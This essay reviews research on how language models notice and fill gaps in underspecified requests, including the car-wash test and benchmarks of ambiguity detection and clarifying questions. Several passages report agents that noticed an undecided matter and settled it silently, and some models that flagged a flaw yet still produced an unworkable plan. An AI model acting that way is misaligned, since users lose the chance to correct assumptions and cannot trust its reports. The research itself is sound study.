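The most common reason users interrupted Claude Code, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. In those cases Claude Code had gone ahead with something missing or wrong, and the user noticed. Experienced users interrupt more often than beginners, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Letting the agent guess and the user step in looks workable, at least for programmers who watch the work and can recognise a mistake.

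Most of what agents do also seems easy to reverse. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). That favours making assumptions in most cases, but the few irreversible actions can still account for most of the harm. If guesses are wrong equally often for both kinds of action, and an irreversible mistake does 200 times as much harm as a reversible one, that 0.8% of actions causes more than 60% of the total harm.

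Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, which seems to contradict the chat prompt. The two policies are compatible if a bad guess wastes more time in an hour-long programming task than in a chat.

### How dependable the guesses are

Assuming is a good policy only if the assumptions are mostly right and stay right. Yang and colleagues found that models dependably met 41.1% of unstated requirements. They also found that underspecified prompts were twice as likely to get worse when a developer changed the model or the wording, with accuracy sometimes falling by more than 20%. The p in the rule can therefore change with the model or the wording, even when the user wants the same thing. For example, a travel chatbot may mention visas without being told to, then stop when the developer switches to a new model.

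Yang and colleagues found that stating every requirement doesn't reliably help. Models have a limited ability to follow instructions, and requirements can conflict, as when a developer wants short answers that also cover visas, the weather and insurance. Standard prompt optimisers, programs that rewrite a prompt and keep the versions that score best, helped little. Yang and colleagues designed optimisers that take the requirements into account, and these did better than the alternatives by a modest 4.8% on average. The researchers recommend that developers look for requirements they haven't thought of, test for them and keep monitoring the results.

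These findings partly support the case for making assumptions, because even someone who knows every requirement and has time to write them all down may do better to leave some to the model. But they also show that leaving the important ones to the model's defaults works poorly.

The rule helps with that choice because a developer writes a prompt once and many people use it. If leaving out a detail leads to a wrong guess 30% of the time, and each wrong guess wastes two minutes of a user's time, users lose 100 hours over 10,000 conversations. A developer who can prevent this with a sentence should nearly always write it, while a person planning a single dinner might reasonably leave it out.

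### Assumptions that the user never sees

Users can't correct an assumption they don't see, yet the usual defence of guessing relies on them to correct mistakes. Someone expecting eight guests who receives a menu for six can change it in two minutes if they notice the number before shopping. If the model never mentioned the number, they may not notice until everyone sits down. The low value of C that justified the guess applies only to mistakes caught early.

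Silent assumptions also distort the estimate of p. Developers learn about bad guesses partly from users' complaints and corrections. Users who never notice a mistake don't report it, so guessing silently will tend to look more successful than it is.

Defenders of assuming can reply that the model should state the guess, which costs less than a question. Take a 30% chance of error again, and suppose the user needs six seconds, or 0.1 minutes, to read "assuming six guests". If a mistake caught at once costs two minutes and one caught late costs an hour, the averages are:

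- silent assumption, with mistakes caught late: 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes
- clarifying question: 1 minute
- stated assumption, with mistakes caught at once: 0.1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.7 minutes

The 70% of users for whom the guess was right lose six seconds each. This answers the objection well, and it suggests that failing to state the guess is the main fault in many chatbot answers, more than failing to ask.

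Stating assumptions has limits. Ten of them take a minute to read, as long as a question does, and users may skip them. A model should therefore state only the few that would matter most if they were wrong. The user also has to respond. Wen and colleagues tested research agents that nobody corrected, and admitting to a guess was not enough by itself to fix the agents' reports.

An agent also has to state its assumptions before it takes actions that are hard to undo, as part of a plan. If it pays some tickets and then says it assumed the user wanted them paid, it has only reported a mistake. OpenAI introduced something similar to this kind of plan in March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show its plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it works. This requires no extra turn, but the user has to be watching. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users with 750 sessions of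 experience let the agent act without any manual approval in more than 40% of sessions.

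## Do models notice that something is missing?

A model can state an assumption or ask about it only if its processing detects that a detail is missing. If models fill gaps because text predictors don't understand requests, they should rarely detect missing details, but if training is the cause, they should often detect them and answer anyway.

### GPT-4 in 2023

The early evidence favoured the sceptics. For *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected 1,645 pairs of English sentences, with labels for whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In 35% of the pairs, the label depends on how the reader interprets an ambiguous sentence. One pair begins "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", which could report that the cat was hit or only express a worry that it was, leaving the question open. Alexander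 Koller, who devised the octopus argument with Bender, co-wrote the paper.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to write out the different readings of ambiguous sentences, crowdworkers accepted 32% of its attempts, compared with about 90% of the readings in the dataset. GPT-4 also had to mark statements as true or false, each beginning with a phrase such as "This may mean" or "This can only mean" and ending with one of the readings. It got 63% right, where guessing would get 50%. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it marked as true that the sentence might mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second.

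Another test didn't require the models to judge anything. Liu, Wu and colleagues had each model write 100 continuations of each clear reading, then measured how much less likely those continuations became after the ambiguous sentence:

extra surprise = average of [log P(continuation | clear reading) − log P(continuation | ambiguous sentence)]

If a model allows for both readings, it should assign higher probability to continuations of either than to continuations of the same sentence with one noun swapped, such as "library" for "school". FLAN-T5, a Google model, passed in 81% of cases, compared with 33% by chance, although crowdworkers had rejected all its attempts to write the readings out. The test is fairly easy, since swapping a noun changes the topic, but the result suggests that a model's probabilities can allow for two readings that the model can't write out. The researchers couldn't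 run the test on GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't make the necessary probabilities available.

### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie looked for the same kind of difference between what models recognise and what they do. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from *AmbigQA*, of which 575 were ambiguous and 425 clear. In one run, the model answered each question. In the other, it judged whether the question was ambiguous and explained why. They repeated both runs with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. Another model, GPT-5 nano, checked whether the answers included a clarifying question or a refusal.

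Without the passages, eight of the ten models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. Yet seven of the ten answered more than 95% of those questions, and none asked for clarification on more than 4.9%. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing", and suspect that training rewards answering more than asking clarifying questions.

Labelling an ambiguous question correctly proves little, however, if the model calls most questions ambiguous. Six of the ten models gave that label to more than half of the clear questions too. Balanced accuracy corrects for this:

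balanced accuracy = (share of ambiguous questions labelled ambiguous + share of clear questions labelled clear) ÷ 2

A model that calls everything ambiguous scores 100% on the ambiguous half and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. The table gives percentages, with balanced accuracy calculated from the published results.

| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled correctly | Clear questions labelled correctly | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with passages | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
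|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 62 | 64 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 58.6 | 60 | 62 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 38.1 | 59 | 63 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 50.8 | 56 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 94.1 | 55 | 59 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 39.5 | 52 | 51 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 62 | 67 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 38.4 | 54 | 62 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
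| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 31.8 | 51 | 58 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 36.7 | 52 | 56 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Random guessing on this many questions could score about three percentage points above or below 50%. Three of the ten models score within that range without the passages, and the best reaches 62%. These scores are too low to say that the models know when something is missing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked the most questions, asked slightly more often when nothing was missing.

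The models did recognise some ambiguity. In *AmbigQA*, all ten called the original questions ambiguous more often than the reworded, single-answer versions, by 7 to 23 percentage points. The low scores may also partly reflect the judging instructions, which count a question as ambiguous if it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts". Read strictly, this definition covers many ordinary questions.

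A model can also correctly label a question ambiguous for the wrong reason. Su and Cardie sorted the models' explanations by the kind of gap they described, and found that the models cited shared names more often than people did, and scope much less often. A model that calls a question about fighting in the First World War ambiguous because of a name has missed the gap that matters.

The best evidence that models can get better at judging ambiguity without asking about it more often comes from the retrieved passages. They raised balanced accuracy for nine of the ten models, but no model asked about ambiguous questions more often. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's balanced accuracy rose from 62% to 67%, while the share of ambiguous questions it asked about fell from 2.3% to 0.3%.

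### Whether the instructions discouraged questions

The models may have asked so few questions because of their instructions. Su and Cardie write that they told each model to answer the question "directly", but they don't print the exact wording. A model that follows such an instruction has good reason not to ask, even if it notices that something is missing.

They also list accuracies for a run labelled "refuse if ambiguous", and these hardly differ from the main results. GPT-4o answered 53.4% of the ambiguous questions correctly in the main run and 53.6% in this one. When asked to judge these questions, it had labelled 80% of them ambiguous. If it had refused to answer those, its accuracy could not have exceeded about 20%. Permission to refuse apparently made little difference, though without the instruction's wording it is hard to know how clearly the model was told it could refuse. In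 the film experiment by Herlihy and colleagues, GPT-4 did ask about missing factors when explicitly instructed to.

The smallest figures in the table are not very reliable. GPT-5 nano labeled GPT-4.1 as answering 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, refusing none and asking for clarification on 0.3%. By the study's own definitions, at least 99% of the replies must therefore be answers with no question or refusal, but GPT-5 nano counted only 91.7%. Its mistakes are more frequent than most of the clarification rates it measured. The ten models are also old, all released before 2026. The text refers to Claude 3.5 models, but one table lists Claude 4.5 versions.

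### Questions with the subject removed

*Wrong with Confidence* found a much higher rate when it tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, in May 2026. The researchers removed the main subject from 142 factual questions. A question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of these prompts, with little difference between models. They declined only 12 of the 710 complete prompts, and nine of those were faulty because they mentioned answer options that the prompt didn't include.

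The instructions don't explain the difference from the ten models' rates, because these five were also told to answer, "accurately and concisely". Newer models may explain some of the difference, and the 33.7% includes refusals as well as questions. But the main reason is probably that the gap is visible in the wording, since "this chief" refers to nobody. Many of the gaps in *AmbigQA* are visible only to a reader who knows the subject. Sceptics can accept that a model spots obvious gaps, so this result is weaker evidence against their view than the 33.7% suggests.

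The 33.7% figure also depends on a correction. When a reply only asked for the missing information, the two raters at first marked it wrong or, in a few cases, right. The researchers then reviewed these replies with AI help and reclassified 238 of them. Those 238 and one reply that ran out of space make up the entire 33.7%. The correction was reasonable, and the researchers published each reply's original label. Without the correction, the study would have found almost no requests for clarification.

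The models answered the other two-thirds of the prompts. Nearly half of these answers were correct, and some were sensible guesses because the rest of the question still narrowed the possibilities. The models used cautious wording such as "I think" in 27% of the wrong answers, compared with 22% of wrong answers to complete questions. That difference could be due to chance, so the wording gives little sign that the models noticed the gap.

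### Reading a model's internal activity

Replies can't reveal a gap that a model registers but doesn't mention, so some researchers look inside the model. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one particular fact from these numbers. Researchers collect hidden states for several hundred questions, half of them unanswerable, and find the weights that best separate the two halves:

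P(unanswerable) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

The h values are the numbers in the hidden state, the w values are the weights, b is a constant and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. If a probe this simple works on questions it wasn't trained on, the hidden state contains information about whether a question can be answered.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained such probes on six open-weight models, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. They scored each probe by how often it rated a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On new questions from the same dataset, the average scores were between 0.94 and 0.98. A probe trained on one set of maths problems with missing information scored between 0.77 and 0.97 on another. Probes transferred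 about as well between two sets in which the unanswerable questions came with a passage that lacked the answer. Classifiers that used only which words occurred did far worse on these sets, so the probes weren't relying only on vocabulary.

The probes transferred less reliably between different kinds of gap. A probe trained on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, performed close to chance on one set of maths problems. Kamiński and colleagues leave open whether models represent such questions separately, because the result depended on which layer they probed and whether they controlled for vocabulary.

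To test the probes in conversations, the researchers built 423 in which a user reveals a task one requirement at a time, and labelled the point at which the model had enough information. For three of the four models, probes trained on single questions scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the layers where they normally worked best. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to give the opposite of the right answer. Probes trained on the conversations scored about 0.93, but a word-count classifier that saw only the user's messages reached 0.91. The hidden states contain the information, but they may contain little more than counting words would reveal.

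### Acting on the signal

Kamiński and colleagues then used the probes to decide when the model should ask for clarification. Whenever the probe indicated that information was missing, the model had to ask one question, which a simulated user answered. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed correctly. The "recap" column shows results for a method that uses no probe and instead restates all the user's messages to the model before its final answer.

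| Model | No intervention | Probe decides when to ask | True labels decide when to ask | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 83.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 59.8 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 82.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 50.6 | 58.4 | 66.0 | 63.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 81.1 | 85.3 | 86.1 | 85.6 |

The probe clearly helped two models, made no reliable difference to Ministral and made Qwen worse. Between 74% and 88% of the questions it triggered came when something was missing, and asking equally often at random did much worse. Using the true labels to time questions perfectly would have gained at most eight points over the probe, and even then Qwen did worse than when left alone. The researchers conclude that most of the remaining trouble lies in how models use the answer to a clarifying question, rather than in when they ask it.

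On single questions, the probe made all four models better at declining unanswerable ones, but a one-line instruction to abstain worked even better. One reason is that a cut-off learned from some datasets doesn't suit others. For Qwen and Granite, the probe flagged nearly all the maths problems but none of the questions about passages in one dataset. An instruction needs no cut-off, and its success also shows that the model can act on whatever it has detected.

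### Impossible questions

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) tested whether models use it by changing their hidden states and observing the effects. They used questions that have no answer because they break a formal rule. One asks for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Another asks what Python returns for (1).startswith("1"), which is an error because 1 is a number, not text. Models often answer "0" to the first and "True" to the second.

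For each model, they averaged the hidden states for impossible questions and for answerable ones, after removing the main patterns that the answerable questions share. The difference between the averages is a direction in the space of hidden states. A new question's position along this direction separated impossible from answerable questions with an average score of 0.94, on the same scale as before, across 11 models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

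Du and Hu compared the direction that represents impossibility with the one that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. They used the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.087, so the trained refusal mechanism hardly responds to impossibility. Du and Hu call this a routing failure because the model detects that there is no answer, but that signal doesn't reliably make it decline.

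Pushing Mistral-7B's hidden states along the impossibility direction made the model more likely to treat a question as invalid, and pushing them the opposite way made it less likely. The effects were between 33 and 44 percentage points larger than for a push in a random direction. Results for three other models were mixed, especially in maths, where stronger pushes often made the output incoherent.

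Another of their results is harder for the strict sceptic to explain. The impossibility signal was already present in six models that had only been pretrained, with an average score of about 0.98. Evidently, a model can learn to tell these questions apart just by predicting text. The result also complicates the idea that post-training suppresses what models know, because the refusal direction was already nearly at right angles to the impossibility direction before post-training, and post-training did little to bring them closer together.

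An impossible question is only a rough stand-in for an incomplete request, since the cotangent of −540° is undefined no matter what detail the user adds. Du and Hu limit their claims to formal impossibility. The same pushes had weaker effects on questions whose answers were missing from a passage. They use "the model knows" to mean only that a simple measurement can find the signal.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which recognizing a name affects whether a model answers. Researchers found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a set of linked internal features, that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When a prompt includes a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features switch this circuit off and Claude answers. For the unknown "Michael Batkin", the circuit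 stays on and Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude said that Batkin plays chess.

The circuit can misfire when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. It may also be badly suited to ambiguous questions, though Anthropic didn't test this. Names such as Rochester and Clay Matthews are familiar because of a city and a footballer. If familiarity switches the circuit off, a name shared by two well-known people could switch it off at least as easily as a name that belongs to one. The method captures only part of what the model computes, even for short prompts.

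### The newest models

In tests from autumn 2026, recent models showed that they can notice some gaps very reliably. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes a test in which a user tells an agent that there is only one record, but the agent finds two. In 80 runs each, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 always read both records and never took the action. In a version where the records were behind a note, the newest Claude and GPT models acted in up to 14% of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as readily with two records as with one.

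Other agents noticed an open question and settled it themselves. In an example from *EA-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 had to buy camping supplies, and the right order depended on whether to count what a friend had promised to bring. It ordered four pads and reported that "Sam's conditional pad pledge was not counted." Another model, Astra, failed to create a task because it had excluded a "pending" revision. The words "conditional" and "pending" show that both models had noticed that something was undecided, but neither asked the user. Both passed the same tasks when they had complete instructions. These selected examples don't show how often this happens.

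*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models identify missing information early in their written reasoning, but are worse at declining to answer than the same models without the reasoning training.

Warning a model that some questions are unanswerable can make more difference than using a newer model. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol multiple-choice medical questions without such a warning. For 162 of them, mostly about an organ that doesn't exist, the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose it for only 8.6% of these, although it got 94.6% of the answerable questions right. In an earlier study, the much older GPT-4o scored 3.7% on unanswerable questions without a warning and between 44% and 52% with one. This increase suggests that the model can tell the two kinds of question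 apart, although a warning may also make a model choose "I don't know" more often in general.

### Noticing a gap and understanding a request

Noticing that something is missing doesn't take much understanding. In the conversations that Kamiński and colleagues built, counting words detected missing information almost as well as reading the model's hidden states. A reply such as "Could you give me more details?" is therefore weak evidence that a model has grasped a request. A question about the right detail is better evidence, because the model has to work out what the user is trying to do and which missing fact would change the result.

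On that measure, the newest models do less well. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. When users wanted information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model exceeded 5%. But only 24% of the 609 questions all the agents asked across the benchmark were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about requirements the user had already stated.

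*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) found a similar weakness in tasks where an agent has to question someone to learn the facts it needs for a plan. For every model, failing to discover facts hurt its results more than mistakes in solving the problem did. On 58% of the tasks, the first plan from GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model, was impossible to carry out. These agents had every opportunity to ask questions, so reluctance to ask can't be the whole explanation. They also had trouble working out what they needed to know.

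A model that misses a gap in a question may still understand it. People who understand a question may also miss a gap that only a search would reveal, and Su and Cardie didn't measure how many people would spot the gaps in *AmbigQA* unaided.

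## Do models supply details that any person would infer?

The fairest way to test the claim that models lack understanding is with details that any person could infer, because a correct answer takes no private information. One such test spread across social media in February 2026. A user of the social network Mastodon told ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash, a fact the user left unstated.

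If text predictors lack understanding, as some argue, we would expect mistakes like this one. Many people have written that walking is better than driving for short trips, but few have explained that you need to take your car to the car wash.

### The first results

Four days after the post, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported a larger trial for Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models. Each model received the question with no other instructions and had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a reasoning field. On a single try, 42 of the 53 models chose walk. When Wunderlich then ran the question ten times on each model, only five chose drive every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. GPT-5 chose drive seven times, and 33 models never chose it.

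Opper also sells tools for adding context to prompts, and the article ends by recommending that approach, so the company benefits if models look unreliable without help. But the test is easy to repeat, and Opper published the data from every run. The models also can't have learned the answer from the online discussion, which was only days old. Ten runs are too few to rank models precisely, since a model that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of a perfect score.

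The wrong answers typically explained that walking 50 metres is quicker, saves fuel and is better for the environment. Some of the right answers were no better reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar first chose drive because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs it gave the same argument but chose walk every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the missing detail, writing that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walk.

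Wunderlich also had a survey company, Rapidata, ask 10,000 people the question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs. Rapidata runs short surveys inside mobile apps, where people have little reason to think hard, so more would probably get it right if they actually had a car to wash.

### Whether the question is badly posed

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some social media users took the answers as proof that AI isn't intelligent, while others blamed the people who asked the question for writing a "stupid and unclear example".

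The question is arguably unclear. Listeners normally assume that a question is sincere, and someone whose dirty car is in the driveway has no need to ask how to get to a car wash. A cooperative listener may therefore look for a situation in which the question makes sense. Perhaps the car is already at the car wash and the user is going to collect it, in which case walking is right. Some of the 28.5% of people who chose "walk" may have reasoned this way.

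The models' mistakes don't fit this explanation well. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and it never recommended driving. In another 20 runs, Jo added a profile saying that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway. The profile ruled out the possibility that the car was already at the car wash, but the model recommended driving only six times. About 70% of the failed replies in the study considered only the distance, about 20% added arguments about fuel or the environment, and the other 10% acknowledged that the car had to be there but still recommended walking.

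Two IBM researchers disagree that the models should have asked why the user was going to the car wash. Chris Hay says such questions "would get annoying really quickly", and Marina Danilevsky says people would "go crazy" if a model always asked what they meant. They are surely right about this request, because a clarifying question would take up the user's time to get a detail the model could have inferred.

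### The same errand without the constraint

A right answer is also hard to interpret. A model might recommend driving because the car has to be at the car wash, or only because it tends to recommend driving. To separate these possibilities, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with a version in which the unstated requirement, or "hidden constraint", no longer applies. For example, if the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car isn't needed and walking is the better answer. A model that takes account of the constraint should switch to walking, while one that merely favours driving will still recommend it.

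They measure this with a selectivity score. For the car wash it is:

S = P(drive | washing the car) − P(drive | buying a gift card)

A model that always switches correctly scores 1. A model that always says drive scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though it would get full marks on the original question. A model that always says walk also scores 0.

A model can therefore answer these questions correctly out of caution, without working out what the errand requires. The action that satisfies the constraint is often the more careful or laborious one, such as taking the car or using a service certified for the job, and a model that has learned to give careful advice may choose it for that reason alone. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) used 100 brainteasers, including one about whether to walk or drive a rental car back to the return lot. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking got 80.3% right and GPT-4o got 39.7%,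 but because the test had only trick questions, without paired versions, it can't show how much of either score came from caution.

### How distance changes the answer

Li and colleagues first examined seven open-weight models, whose exact probabilities they could read. They gave each model the question followed by the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

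A positive score means that "walk" is more likely than "drive". At a score of 2.4, for example, it is about 11 times as likely. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and repeated the test with a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car.

The score for the car wash fell gradually as the distance grew, much as it did for the coffee shop. If the hidden constraint had determined the answer, the score would have stayed below zero at every distance, because the car has to be at the car wash however close it is.

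| Model | Score for coffee shop, 10 m away | Score for car wash, 10 m away | Tested distance at which it first favoured driving for coffee | Tested distance at which it first favoured driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
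| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Every model favoured walking to the car wash less than walking to the coffee shop, but in six of the seven the short distance outweighed the purpose of the trip. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance only because it had little preference for walking to begin with. Its score for the car wash still fell as the distance grew. Li and colleagues found the same pattern for filling up at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre.

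Part of the difference between the two trips may come from the wording of the questions rather than any grasp of the errand. The coffee question doesn't mention a car, and the word "car" alone could make "drive" more likely. Some of these models also answer badly when there is no hidden constraint. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away.

The method also didn't let the models write out their reasoning, so it measured something like a first impulse. Results can depend heavily on the choice of method. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving for all six wordings of the car wash question with this method, but chose it in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs.

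### One hundred matched pairs

Li and colleagues built CORE-100 to test models on 100 everyday scenarios, each written in two versions that differ by at most a few words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough for a person to carry easily. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of them agreed on the best action and the change of wording reversed it. The car wash question was apparently excluded, because its label from an earlier test set is on a list of 15 scenarios that failed these checks even after a rewrite. The list doesn't show which check it failed.

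In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between two actions. The table shows how often they chose the action that satisfies the constraint, first when the constraint applied and then when it didn't.

| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 |
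| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |

The best models are about as selective as people. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than the raters, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The raters' score is also somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep. These raters were trained and paid, unlike the app users in Rapidata's survey.

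Every model's score was inflated by a cautious tendency to act as if a constraint applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but it also acted as if one applied in 18% of the cases where none did. GPT-5.4 made the same mistake in 31% of those cases. It was right 92% of the time when the constraint applied, but only 80.5% of the time across the versions with and without the constraint.

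Selectivity counts the two mistakes equally, although one is usually more serious than the other. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but walking to the car wash to get a car cleaned wastes the whole trip. A model that leans towards the careful option may therefore be following a sensible policy. A low score is stronger evidence of poor understanding when the model often misses constraints that do apply.

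Most of those misses were of one kind. In 16 of the scenarios, something has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. When this constraint applied, the models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of constraint, such as a shop not offering the service. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models said to drive in 46% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every answer right in these 16 scenarios when the constraint applied, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models "have not solved the car-wash problem" is true only of some models.

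The models did much better when the prompt stated the missing detail. With an added clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", all ten chose correctly at least 95% of the time. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. So these models can nearly always use the missing fact when it is in the prompt, but they have difficulty supplying it themselves.

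### Reasoning templates

A prompt that doesn't state the fact can also get a model to supply it. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer in the four steps of STAR (situation, task, action and result), a template job candidates use to prepare for interviews. The template doesn't mention cars, but it raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 17 out of 20.

The task step seems to explain the improvement. In all 17 correct replies, the model described the task as something that had to happen to the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described getting the person there. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a sentence about moving the car makes a recommendation to drive much more likely. The template also worked far better than the profile that said where the car was, so prompting this model to think about the goal helped more than giving it extra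 facts.

The effect did not carry over to a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt, the model answered correctly 20 times out of 20, and then 100 out of 100. Jo then put the same four steps inside the prompt of InterviewMate, an interview coaching program, which is more than 60 lines long. The model answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

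Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion before it reasons. In one separate trial, the reply began "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving. Most of the failures didn't follow this pattern. With the profile that produced no correct answers, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be there, even after the conclusion. The longer prompt also told the model to speak as a candidate in a job interview, so length and word order were not the only changes. Jo tested one question on one family of models, and didn't measure how often Sonnet 4.6 would answer correctly without the template.

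Neither of Jo's studies included a version in which walking was correct, so the template may only have made the model favour driving. Li and colleagues checked for this by testing three similar prompts on four models. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal required, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly improved selectivity, by just 0.041. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1 had little room to improve when the constraint applied, but GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4 missed it 12.6% and 8.4% of the time. No prompt reduced either figure by more than 0.4 percentage points.

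Some prompts made matters worse. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable cut its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. It still got the constrained versions right, but it applied the constraint in many more of the cases that had none. A test with only constrained versions would not have revealed this problem.

### Knowing a fact without using it

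These studies suggest that models often have the knowledge they need but fail to apply it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, running without a system prompt, recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model then corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo acknowledges that this question gives away the answer, but a model that didn't know what happens at a car wash couldn't have used the hint.

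Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a larger study, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* They wrote 1,145 requests for help with plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each includes numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't go on to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. The more numbers a request contained, the worse the models did on average, just as a shorter distance made the open models more likely to recommend walking.

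These low scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote requests when a model noticed the problem in them, and kept those that caused failures. The models also differed in what they did after noticing a problem. GLM-5.1 mentioned the problem but still helped with the plan in 44% of all its replies, compared with 13.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

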